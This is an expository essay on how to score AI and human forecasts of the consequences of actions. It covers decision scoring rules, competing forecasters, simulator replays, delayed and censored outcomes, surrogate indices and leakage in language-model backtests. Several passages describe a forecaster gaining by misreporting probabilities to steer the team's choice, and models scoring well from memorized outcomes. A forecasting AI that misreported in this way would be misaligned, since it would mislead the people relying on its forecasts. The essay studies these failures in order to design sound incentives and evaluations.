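A forecaster with a stake in the outcome has a reason to recommend the best action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as selling the forecaster shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen fix succeeds, and the price rises gradually from $0 to $1 as the forecaster buys more. A forecaster who believes the fix has a 60% chance of success buys every share that costs less than 60 cents. The number of shares bought reveals the forecaster's probability, and the forecaster makes more money if the team chooses A.

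For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to a small change to the Brier score, subtracting 1 from the loss whenever the action succeeds. An honest forecaster's expected loss is then

$$q(1-q) - q = -q^2$$

That is −0.36 for A and −0.0025 for B, so the forecaster now prefers A. The rule is no longer symmetric, because it treats success as better than failure.

This method requires someone to put a value on every outcome, and it reveals only the expected value of the recommended action. Suppose one change is certain to gain $1,000, and another has a 90% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $8,000. Both have an expected value of $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule which always rewards the best recommendation can't also strictly reward the forecaster for revealing which of these distributions is right. Any extra reward for accuracy would give the forecaster a reason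 to recommend actions with predictable outcomes. This is a serious limitation for consequence forecasts, because the reader most needs to know about the 10% chance of a large loss.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found a partial solution. If the team knows that the actions' expected values differ by at least some amount, it can add a reward for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action attractive. In the example, A's chance of success is 0.55 higher than B's. The team could give 1 point for success and up to 0.5 points for accuracy, and the forecaster would expect 0.98 points from A and 0.53 from B. But the team must already know a good deal about the actions to know how much their expected values differ.

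### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one on the difference between its loss and the average loss of the others. Steering the team toward B no longer improves a forecaster's score, because the other forecasters can predict B just as easily.

The team also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. One option is to believe the most favorable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.04 for A and the other honestly reports 0.6, so the team tries A. The dishonest forecaster's expected loss is 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the honest one. If both report 0.04, either can make their expected loss 0.31 lower than the other's by switching to the honest 0.6. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't work either, because the team would try B and the honest forecaster would score better.

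Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the team takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Among symmetric rules, only this kind of competition between forecasters achieves that, so a developer is unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice, one forecaster may know that the nightly backup reads the column while another doesn't. The evidence that competition also works when knowledge is unequal comes from a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained there on an ordinary loss became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the simulated user's results stopped improving. When the models were trained with competition, both their accuracy across all actions and the user's results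 kept improving. Forecasters still have little incentive to be accurate about actions the team never takes, although sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions can fix this.

### Forecasts that make themselves wrong

Even an honest forecaster may be unable to give a correct forecast if people respond to it. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every possible forecast is wrong. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. If the forecast is 0.9, the officials act and there is no outbreak, but if it is 0.1, they do nothing and there is one.

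Two conditional forecasts solve the problem: a large outbreak without distancing, and none with it. Both are correct whatever the officials do. For a conditional forecast like this to work, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. In symbols, if *F* is the forecast, *a* the action and *Y* the outcome,

$$P(Y \mid a, F) = P(Y \mid a)$$

Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition guarantees a correct forecast exists. It is also the only condition that guarantees this when we know which things can influence which, but not how.

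The condition is easy to violate if the action is described too loosely. For example, a team may go ahead with "the rename" after a warning about billing, but have engineers watch the billing run closely and repair it within seconds. The forecast has then changed the outcome without changing whether the team did the rename. "Rename with nobody watching" and "rename with an engineer on call" should therefore be separate actions. Hudson gives the similar example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying a meal. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy one restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there.

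The existence of a correct forecast doesn't give the forecaster a reason to report it. The forecasts for A and B were already conditional, and the forecaster still benefited from lying. Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to remove the advantage of predictable actions by scoring an estimate of the excess, which is the part of the loss that the forecaster could have avoided. If the team takes the same action *n* times and a share *p̂* of the attempts succeed, the estimate for a forecast *f* under the Brier score is

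$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in *p̂*. An honest forecaster expects an excess of zero for both A and B, so it gains nothing by steering. However, a forecaster loses nothing by lying about an action that nobody takes. The team also needs at least two attempts at each action it takes. This is possible in a simulator, which can repeat the same action thousands of times, but not for an action like renaming a particular column, which a company can do only once.

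### Replaying the same moment

A tester can see what each of two actions would do by saving the complete state of a simulated world, running one action, restoring the state and running the other. Su and colleagues restored software systems this way before testing changes. If chance affects the outcome, the tester repeats each action from the saved state with different random numbers. The share of an action's runs in which an effect occurs estimates the probability of that effect, and the difference between the two actions' shares estimates how much the choice of action changes it.

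*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used replays to test 24 language models. Each model read a report on a simulated world and forecast what would happen next. The researchers then ran that world forward 1,000 times from the saved state. In the epidemic simulation, they did this both with and without vaccination.

| Simulator | Saved states | What the models forecast |
|---|---|---|
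| Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity | 15 cities, each at years 20 and 30 | disasters and city statistics 3 to 10 years later |
| FreeCiv, a strategy game | 8 games between five computer-controlled civilizations, at turn 60 | events and quantities at turns 90 to 210 |
| Starsim, a disease model | 4 regions of 5,000 simulated people, on day 20 | new infections by day 40 or day 60 |

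With 1,000 replays, an estimated probability of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.015, which is precise enough for Lee and colleagues to calculate each forecast's excess score. Extremely rare events are harder to score because they may never appear in the replays.

### Rare events and ranges in simulated worlds

In the city simulator, the models overestimated the probability of rare events. On 940 questions about events that occurred in at most 5% of replays, the average true probability was 0.015, while the models' average forecasts were between 0.05 and 0.30. None of the models did better than a constant forecast of 0.05, although that baseline has an unfair advantage because it was chosen knowing that every event in the set is rare. More capable models overestimated less. The models did better on events of intermediate probability, where 17 of the 24 beat a base rate calculated from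 other cities.

Part of the overestimation comes from how the researchers selected the questions. Suppose a set of events all look the same in the report, but half have a true probability of 0.01 and the other half 0.19. The best forecast from the report is 0.10 for every event, which is perfectly calibrated across the whole set but looks ten times too high on the first half.

The FreeCiv results fit this explanation. The models' forecasts for rare events averaged between 0.13 and 0.34, against a true average of 0.02. But their forecasts for events of intermediate probability were too low on average, and had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities of those events. This looks more like difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones than a general tendency to exaggerate.

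But selection can't fully explain the city results. The base-rate forecast was subject to the same selection, and 8 of the 24 models still did worse than that forecast on rare events. A team that takes precautions at a probability of 5% would waste a lot of effort if it relied on one of those models.

The models' ranges also missed the outcome too often. In FreeCiv, their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of the replayed values, but they contained between 22% and 77%. The ranges may have been too low as well as too narrow. At 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when only 25% should have been. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after turn 60, and the models apparently didn't allow for enough growth, so widening the ranges equally in both directions would have been a poor remedy.

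In another FreeCiv test, the models revised their forecasts after being given a true fact about the future. When the fact mattered, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time but misjudged how far. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. This skill differs from predicting the effect of an action, because learning that two civilizations will go to war is evidence about how hostile they already were, while starting a war between them is not.

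### Forecasts with and without vaccination

The disease simulator tests an action directly by vaccinating 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The models forecast new infections in each case and without a vaccine.

Lee and colleagues scored these forecasts with the CRPS, adjusted so that a forecast matching the distribution of replays scores 0 and worse forecasts score higher. The models' average score was 1.08 with 25% vaccinated, 0.69 with 50% and 0.34 with 90%. The forecasts probably improved because widespread vaccination leaves fewer infections to predict. A forecast that ignored the vaccine scored 2.86. All 23 models that answered every question beat that score, so their forecasts took the vaccine into account.

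The models were worse at predicting the epidemic itself. For the scenario without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 beat a standard textbook calculation that used only the numbers in the report. The other models had the information they needed but didn't work out what it implied. An agent that could run the calculation would presumably avoid much of this error. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the same models might do better at a higher one.

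### What simulated worlds can show about the real one

To check whether an error found in the game FreeCiv also occurs with real data, Lee and colleagues tested 28 models on US measles records from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, a larger error than in FreeCiv. The two cases have little in common except that the quantities can grow quickly, so the models probably underestimate growth in general.

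This is good evidence about one error, but it doesn't validate the simulators in general. The models' overall scores agreed closely with two leaderboards for forecasting real events and only weakly with a third. More capable models tend to do better on all such tests, and the agreement that remains after accounting for this could be due to chance. Nobody has yet shown that training on simulated worlds improves forecasts of real events.

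A simulator is most useful for finding errors in how a forecaster uses the information it has. It can't show whether the forecaster knows about causes the simulator leaves out. Some error is unavoidable even within the simulated world, because the replays depend on the complete saved state and the models see only a summary. The models have probably also read about these games.

For a coding agent, the most relevant simulator is a copy of the company's own software. It would show whether a rename breaks billing, but not whether customers notice or how another team reacts. If the copy doesn't include the nightly backup, a forecaster could get a perfect score on it and still fail to predict that a rename would break the backup.

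### Errors about the action and errors about the world

A forecaster can be wrong about the situation but right about what an action will change, or the reverse. In this invented example, two forecasters predict infections with and without a vaccine.

| | No vaccine | Vaccine | Effect of vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 2,000 | 1,600 | −400 |
| Forecaster X | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| Forecaster Y | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

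An official deciding whether to vaccinate should rely on Forecaster X, even though Forecaster Y has a much smaller average error, 200 infections compared with 1,000.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a measure that captures this difference. They make a small change to an action and compare the predicted change in the outcome, Δ̂, with the true change, Δ:

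$$\text{action-sensitivity error} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

An error that is the same in both branches cancels out. Forecaster X would score 0, and Forecaster Y, who predicts that the vaccine changes nothing, would score 1.

Gaggar and colleagues applied the measure to world models for a simulated robot that pushes a cube or inserts a peg. One version learned only from expert demonstrations, and the other from the same kind of demonstrations with random variations added to the actions. Both predicted the robot's next state about equally well, but the version trained with variations predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% better for the cube and 48% better for the peg, probably because expert demonstrations contain few examples of what happens when the robot does something different. The measure requires exactly the same starting state for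 both actions, so for now it works only in simulation.

Scoring forecasts only on the actions actually taken can therefore favor the wrong forecaster. *ACTTIME* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forecasting methods on simulated buildings, traffic signals, greenhouses and inventories. In 17.8% of comparisons between two methods, the one that better predicted the results of the actual actions was worse at predicting the effects of alternatives. In 28.4% of comparisons, the one that better predicted those effects was worse at ranking the possible actions.

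*Outcome-Aware Agents* separates a forward model's errors about what an action directly does from its errors about how the change then spreads. It does this by adding a wrapper that handles the direct effect. The model predicts the next state as if there were no action, the wrapper replaces the variables that the action sets with their correct values, and the model predicts the following steps from there. Any improvement comes from correcting how the model handled the action, while the remaining error comes mostly from how it models the world.

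The tests used artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables. On the safety measure, 0 means as safe as planning with the world's true rules, and 1 means no safer than planning as if actions change nothing. In the 10-variable worlds, the wrapper improved one standard model's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and another's from 0.45 to 0.36. Misrepresenting the action therefore explained some of the excess harm, but most of it remained. The best model, which learned a separate rule for each variable, scored 0.25, but it had an unusual advantage because the worlds were built from the same kind of rules. The tests didn't include language models.

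An earlier version of the same paper reported that a causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a common type of neural network. The new version withdraws that claim. The causal model had learned no connections between the variables, and the test didn't require any, because each action directly set the variable that determined safety or success. The Transformer failed mainly because the unsafe values were outside the range of its training data. When the test used values within that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

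A team could adapt the wrapper to a coding agent by asking for the same forecast twice, first showing the agent only the proposed rename, then adding an exact list of the database changes the rename would make. If the second forecast is much better, the agent had misunderstood its own action. If the agent still doesn't predict that the backup will fail, it probably doesn't know that the backup reads the column.

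## Effects that appear late

In the running example, the nightly backup failed soon enough to appear in the table of outcomes. Suppose the team had found the fault only when it tried to restore lost data four months later. Anyone scoring the predictions after the first week would have counted the backup as unharmed, and the agent would have lost no points for leaving it off its list of predicted effects.

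### What goes wrong when the scorer doesn't wait

Suppose an agent lists 100 possible side effects and gives each a 0.3 probability of occurring within a year. The probabilities are right, and an effect that occurs is equally likely to do so at any time in the year. After three months, 7 or 8 of the effects have occurred. The scorer can't mark any of the others absent, because each could still occur in the next nine months, so the only predictions it can score are those whose effects occurred.

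| When and how the scorer scores | Observed frequency | Brier score of 0.3 | Forecast with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months, settled effects only | 100% | 0.49 | 1 |
| After 3 months, counting the rest as absent | 7.5% | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| After 12 months | 30% | 0.21 | 0.3 |

Scoring only the settled effects makes the agent look far too optimistic, and counting unsettled effects as absent makes it look alarmist. The second mistake is easier to overlook because the agent's score looks good. But a forecaster who gave every effect a probability of 0.075 would score better than the agent after three months (0.07) and worse at the end of the year (0.26).

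A team that makes changes continuously always has recent forecasts in its log, so this bias doesn't go away with time. The simplest remedy is a fixed horizon. The scorer leaves every one-year forecast unscored until its year is over, even if the effect occurs in the second week. To get feedback sooner, the team can ask for forecasts at several horizons. In the example, the correct probabilities are 0.025 within one month, 0.075 within three and 0.3 within twelve, and the scorer can score each forecast when its period ends.

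With enough horizons, the forecast becomes a prediction of when the effect will occur. If *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that it has occurred by time *t*, averaging the Brier score of *F*(*t*) over the dates gives the CRPS with time as the quantity. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.3 for the year, but one spreads the risk evenly, which implies 0.075 by three months, and the other puts all of it in the first month. If the first is right, their expected scores at three months are 0.07 and 0.12, so the second forecaster's mistake starts to show long before the year ends. However, someone who also gives 0.075 by three months but expects nothing to happen afterwards gets the same three-month score as the first forecaster.

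### Weighting for censored outcomes

A censored outcome is one that nobody knows yet, because observation stopped or hasn't lasted long enough. Medical statisticians often have this problem, since patients join a study at different times and some leave early. Their version of the Brier score gives more weight to the results they have, to make up for the ones they don't:

$$\text{Brier}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{occurred by } t}\frac{(1-p_i)^2}{G(T_i)} \;+ \sum_{\text{watched until } t,\text{ no effect}}\frac{p_i^2}{G(t)}\right]$$

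Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast probability that effect *i* occurs by the horizon *t*, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the time it occurred. *G*(*u*) is the probability that observation of a case continues at least until time *u*. Cases that dropped out of observation before the horizon without an effect add nothing to the sum, but they still count in *N*.

Suppose a team has watched 40 possible effects for a full year and another 40 for only three months. Each has a 0.3 chance of occurring within a year, as before, and effects occur in exactly the expected numbers.

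| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred in the first 3 months | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Occurred later in the year | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Watched for a year, no effect | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| Watched for 3 months, no effect yet | 37 | 0 | 0 |

The team watched all 80 cases for the first three months and only half of them after that, so each early effect counts once and each later result counts twice. The weighted frequency is 24 out of 80, or 30%, and a forecast of 0.3 gets the correct Brier score of 0.21. Without weights, the frequency would be 35% among the settled cases, or 19% if the scorer counted the unknown cases as having no effect.

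The weights are valid only if observation stops for reasons unrelated to the effect. If engineers reverse a change at the first sign of trouble and then stop watching, the remaining cases will look too safe. The method also needs some cases that the team has watched until the horizon. The first example has none after three months, so *G* at twelve months is zero and no weighting can produce a one-year score.

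### Safety problems found after a drug's approval

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it predicts that the benefits will outweigh the harms. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals.

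For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and three-quarters of the first events came after 2.5 years. An auditor who stopped 2.5 years after each approval would have found problems with only about 18 drugs, or 8% of those studied. Downing and colleagues estimated that 30.8% of drugs had an event within ten years. They had to estimate this because the drugs approved after February 2007 had less than ten years of follow-up.

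Some of the risk was predictable at approval. Events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs, after allowing for other differences, and 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which lets patients use a drug for a serious condition before trials have confirmed its benefit.

Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them (69%) by April 2025, with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count, so the higher rate doesn't mean that cancer drugs are twice as risky as the drugs in that earlier study. Only 6 of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*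 also found safety-related label changes for 69% of drugs for rare diseases, but serious ones for only 14.5%, on average four years after approval.

All these times measure when a regulator acted, which may be long after the first patient was harmed. They also depend on how closely anyone monitored the drugs. Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The regulator may have asked for those analyses because the drugs already seemed riskier, but closer monitoring probably also reveals more harm. A long-range forecast should therefore specify what has to be observed and by whom, for instance "the FDA adds a boxed warning within ten years".

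### Other causes have time to intervene

Waiting longer catches more late effects but also gives unrelated events more time to produce the same outcome. Suppose a service has a 2% chance of breaking in any month for unrelated reasons, and renaming a column adds a separate 5% chance that it breaks in the first month.

| Time since the rename | Broken at least once, with the rename | Broken at least once, without it | Difference |
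|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.9 points |
| 12 months | 25.5% | 21.5% | 3.9 points |

A forecaster who correctly gave the rename a 5% chance of breaking the service would look roughly accurate after one month. After a year, an adjudicator who blamed the rename for every failure would conclude that the forecast should have been five times higher.

A comparison group solves this problem for a large set of actions. The team applies the change to only some services, preferably chosen at random, and takes the difference between the two groups. Causes that affect both groups equally cancel out, but background failures still add noise, which grows over time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table, the team would need about 270 services in each group after one month and about 1,800 after a year. A comparison group also can't show which individual failures the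 rename caused, and it understates the damage if failures spread from one group to the other.

Many actions have no comparison group, because there is only one billing system or one harbor. The next best thing is a dated baseline, a record of conditions before the action and how they were already changing. This would stop an adjudicator from blaming the rename for a fault that was already there, or a housing project for a fall in school enrollment that began years earlier. A baseline can't separate the action's effects from those of a later event, such as a change of supplier a month after the rename. The forecaster can also state what it expects to happen if nobody acts, so that no one has to reconstruct that estimate after seeing the result.

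Long experiments with a control group can detect effects that appear late. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. Those users at first spent less time on the site than the control group, but after a year they spent more. Without a control group, nobody could have separated that change from the effects of everything else that happened to Facebook during the year.

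### Early indicators in place of the final outcome

Simulations can run through a year in seconds, but the effects of real actions can't be sped up. One way to avoid the wait is to predict the late outcome from early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines several early indicators into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method uses historical data to estimate how the indicators relate to that outcome, then applies the relationship to the early results of a new experiment.

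Suppose that in past years, 40% of services with errors in the first week after a change failed within the year, compared with 5% of the others. A new kind of change produces first-week errors in 30% of services, compared with 10% in a comparison group. The predicted failure rates are 15.5% and 8.5%, so after one week the team can estimate the long-term effect as 7 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what has to be true for such an estimate to be right:

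- Nothing hidden influences both who gets the action and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- Once the early indicators and the starting conditions are known, knowing whether the action was taken adds no information about the long-term outcome.
- The relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the experiment as in the historical data.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for side effects. If the change corrupts the backup without causing any errors in the first week, the index won't reflect the damage.

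The method has worked well in some tests. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues could have estimated the effect on average employment over nine years from the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results in 200 experiments at Netflix and found that the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. That figure may partly reflect a large number of experiments with no clear effect at either date. The index identified 79% of the changes that were worth launching according to the 63-day results in one analysis, and 65% in another. The 63-day period is also short compared with the ten years a drug's effects can take to appear.

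Other evidence shows bias in both directions. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang checked several versions of the method against nine long-running randomized trials in poor countries and found that the estimates tended to be too low. We'd expect this if a program also helps people in ways that the early indicators don't capture. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes the opposite error. If people in the historical data received further help later, the index counts the benefits of that help as effects of the early indicators, and so exaggerates what a new program will do by itself.

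A hidden common cause can even give an estimate the wrong sign. People with a lot of free time click more this week and are more likely to remain users next year, so clicks predict loyalty in historical data. But a change that fills the page with clickbait could raise clicks while driving people away. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this reversal the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues report a real example in which Facebook weakened its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after one month by most measures but less active after two years.

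The workshop's participants thought that such reversals were rare, and that the short-term value of the outcome itself was often hard to improve on as a predictor. They have a lot of experience, since large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. But these experiments mostly track outcomes the company wants to improve, so they provide much less evidence about side effects that nobody chose to measure than about direct effects. The participants also concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, partly because a team needs some of those to find out whether its early indicators work.

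### Other forecasters' answers, and the forecaster's own

Reciprocal scoring does not require an outcome. Each forecaster predicts what other skilled forecasters will say and is scored on how close the prediction is. The idea is that forecasters who are trying to match one another but can't coordinate will most naturally converge on the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions that did have answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

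In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how much different policies would reduce a risk. It seems useful when nothing better is available, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes, and it can penalize a forecaster who knows better than the rest. Suppose the other forecasters give a backup a 0.02 chance of failing within a year, while one who has read the backup script believes the chance is 0.6. If the penalty is the squared distance from the others' median, that forecaster gets a penalty of 0.34 for reporting 0.6 and none for reporting 0.02. Copies of the same language model would be an especially poor panel, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

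Consistency checks need only the forecaster's own answers. An agent that gives a 0.3 chance of failure within a month and 0.2 within a year has made a mistake, since the year includes the month. At least one of those numbers must be wrong by 0.05 or more, and the scorer knows this immediately. Risks should also add up properly over time. If the chance in each year is *f* and the years are independent, the chance over *T* years is

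$$1-(1-f)^T$$

so an annual risk of 1% becomes about 63% over a century.

A consistency score is only a partly reliable substitute for accuracy, because forecasters whose answers fit together can still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives every effect a probability of zero is perfectly consistent. Consistency checks are best for finding bad forecasts, and passing them is weak evidence that a forecast is good.

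### Testing on events that have already happened

A team can also ask a model to forecast past events as if they were still in the future. This gives a score at once, even for a ten-year horizon. The method assumes that the model has no information about what happened, which is very hard to ensure with language models.

A question's presence in a dataset can reveal its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined a dataset of questions that had been settled by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not be settled until 2036, so the question could be in the dataset only if the answer was "yes". A model can exploit this form of the early-scoring bias. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had been settled early like this, and that at least 10% of another dataset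 was trivial to answer for similar reasons. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Search engines are a larger source of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for material on about 390 past questions, using date filters to exclude anything published after each question opened. At least one page still revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in 2021, the filter let through a database that was first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. An old article can also reveal later events through a sidebar of current headlines.

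Leaked answers greatly improved a model's Brier scores. On 93 questions where Google had revealed the answer, the model scored 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. A developer who saw only the last score would think search had made the model a much better forecaster, when the clean pages had barely helped. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of the web from the right date, although they didn't test this.

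The model may also have memorized the outcome during training. Telling it to ignore later information doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably determine when information became available. Testers therefore often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign of memorization. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models can't have memorized, and four still did significantly better on the earlier events. A model has more information about the world as it was near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later events even when it hasn't memorized any outcomes.

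Even a partial memory inflates the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome, with weight *w* on the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the honest error, so the Brier score falls by the fraction

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

If a model with no memory of the outcome would have given a probability of 0.2 to an event that happened, its Brier score would be 0.64. A partial memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.6, lowers the score to 0.16. That is 75% of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome for certain. The improvement is largest on events that would have surprised a forecaster without that memory, and those events matter most in a test of side effects.

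Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on the same invented news documents, but removing the real outcomes for one copy. Training on 64 documents that gave a question's outcome improved the Brier score by 0.063 on average, and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions. The formula predicted the size of the gain fairly well but overstated it for the hardest questions.

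Measuring leakage in a model already in use requires an outside reference, such as a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. Using such comparisons, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that would have looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after comparison, though their tests could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05.

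One advantage of testing a coding agent on a company's own past changes is that the results probably never appeared in public training data. But the company's code, tickets and documentation may contain them. If the agent can read a later fix called "restore backup after column rename", it already knows the rename caused a problem, so the test doesn't measure prediction. The company should give the agent a copy of everything as it was the day before each change. For open-source software, such a copy isn't enough, because the fix may have been in the model's training data.

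### Whether short-range skill lasts

Nobody would have to wait ten years to choose between forecasters if those who did well over a month also did well over ten years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the only direct evidence about such long horizons. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 participants gave probabilities that countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes.

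| Average Brier score | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise improved predictions about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Errors grew with the time horizon on both topics, but about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Accuracy therefore lasted longer on the topic where expertise helped, which is some reason to think that skill at shorter horizons carries over to longer ones.

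Part of the growth in error was unavoidable, because more things happen in 25 years than in 5. Only 1 of the 42 nuclear questions came true within five years, and 5 did within 25. Someone who knew those base rates in advance and gave them as the forecast for every question would have had a Brier score of 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. The nuclear experts also scored 0.02 at five years, and they clearly beat the base rate only at 10 and 25 years. The five-year scores could hardly have shown the experts' skill, since there was only one event to predict, and rare side effects pose the same problem.

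This evidence is thin. The five positive answers come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which were on both lists. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the participants spent only about a minute on each country. The results also compare groups, so they don't show whether the individuals with the best five-year scores went on to have the best 25-year scores. Older predictions can't add much because, as Open Philanthropy points out, many were too vague to check, and some concern statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

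Lee and colleagues found that language models' forecasts of growing quantities fell further behind at longer horizons, so accuracy at short range may not last. Skill seems most likely to carry over to longer horizons when the same causes operate throughout. For example, whether renaming a column breaks a service this week depends on which code reads the column, but trouble in three years may depend on whether the one engineer who remembers the old name has left, which the code doesn't show.

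A company could replace its forecasting model several times before it can score a two-year forecast. The training cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, are only four months apart. The score would then describe a model that nobody uses, and the company can't solve this by asking the new model the old question, because its training data may include the answer. The company should instead save every forecast with its date, the model's version and the information the model had. If the versions with better three-month scores also get better two-year scores, the company will have a reason to trust the three-month score of its latest model.

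## Whether better-scored forecasts lead to better decisions

A company may know which of its forecasting models scores best without knowing whether the forecasts help anyone. To help, the forecasts have to be accurate, whoever makes the decisions has to use them, and the decisions have to turn out better as a result. Evidence for one of these conditions isn't evidence for the others.

### A worse score and a better choice

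Suppose a team can rename a column in one step or in two stages and wants the option less likely to break billing.

| | One step | Two stages | Expected Brier score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of a failure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.185 | two stages |
| Forecaster M | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.189 | one step |
| Forecaster N | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.275 | two stages |

Forecaster M is almost perfect, but its two small errors go in opposite directions and reverse the order of the two changes. Forecaster N is much too pessimistic about both changes, but by the same amount, so its errors cancel out when the changes are compared, as in the vaccine example. Over 100 such choices, M's forecasts lead to about 30 billing failures and N's to about 20.

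N's advantage disappears if the team has another option. Suppose a failure costs $10,000, and the team can prevent it by suspending billing during the change, which costs $4,000. The precaution is worth its cost when the probability of failure is above 0.4. Both of N's forecasts are above 0.4, so a team relying on them spends $4,000 every time. With M's forecasts, the team makes the change in one step without the precaution and loses $3,000 on average. With the true probabilities, it would have used two stages without the precaution and lost $2,000 on average. The more useful forecaster therefore depends on the decision. Similarly, two forecasts of software breakages with the same F1 could differ in how well they guided a choice.

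### Forecasts as advice and as a veto

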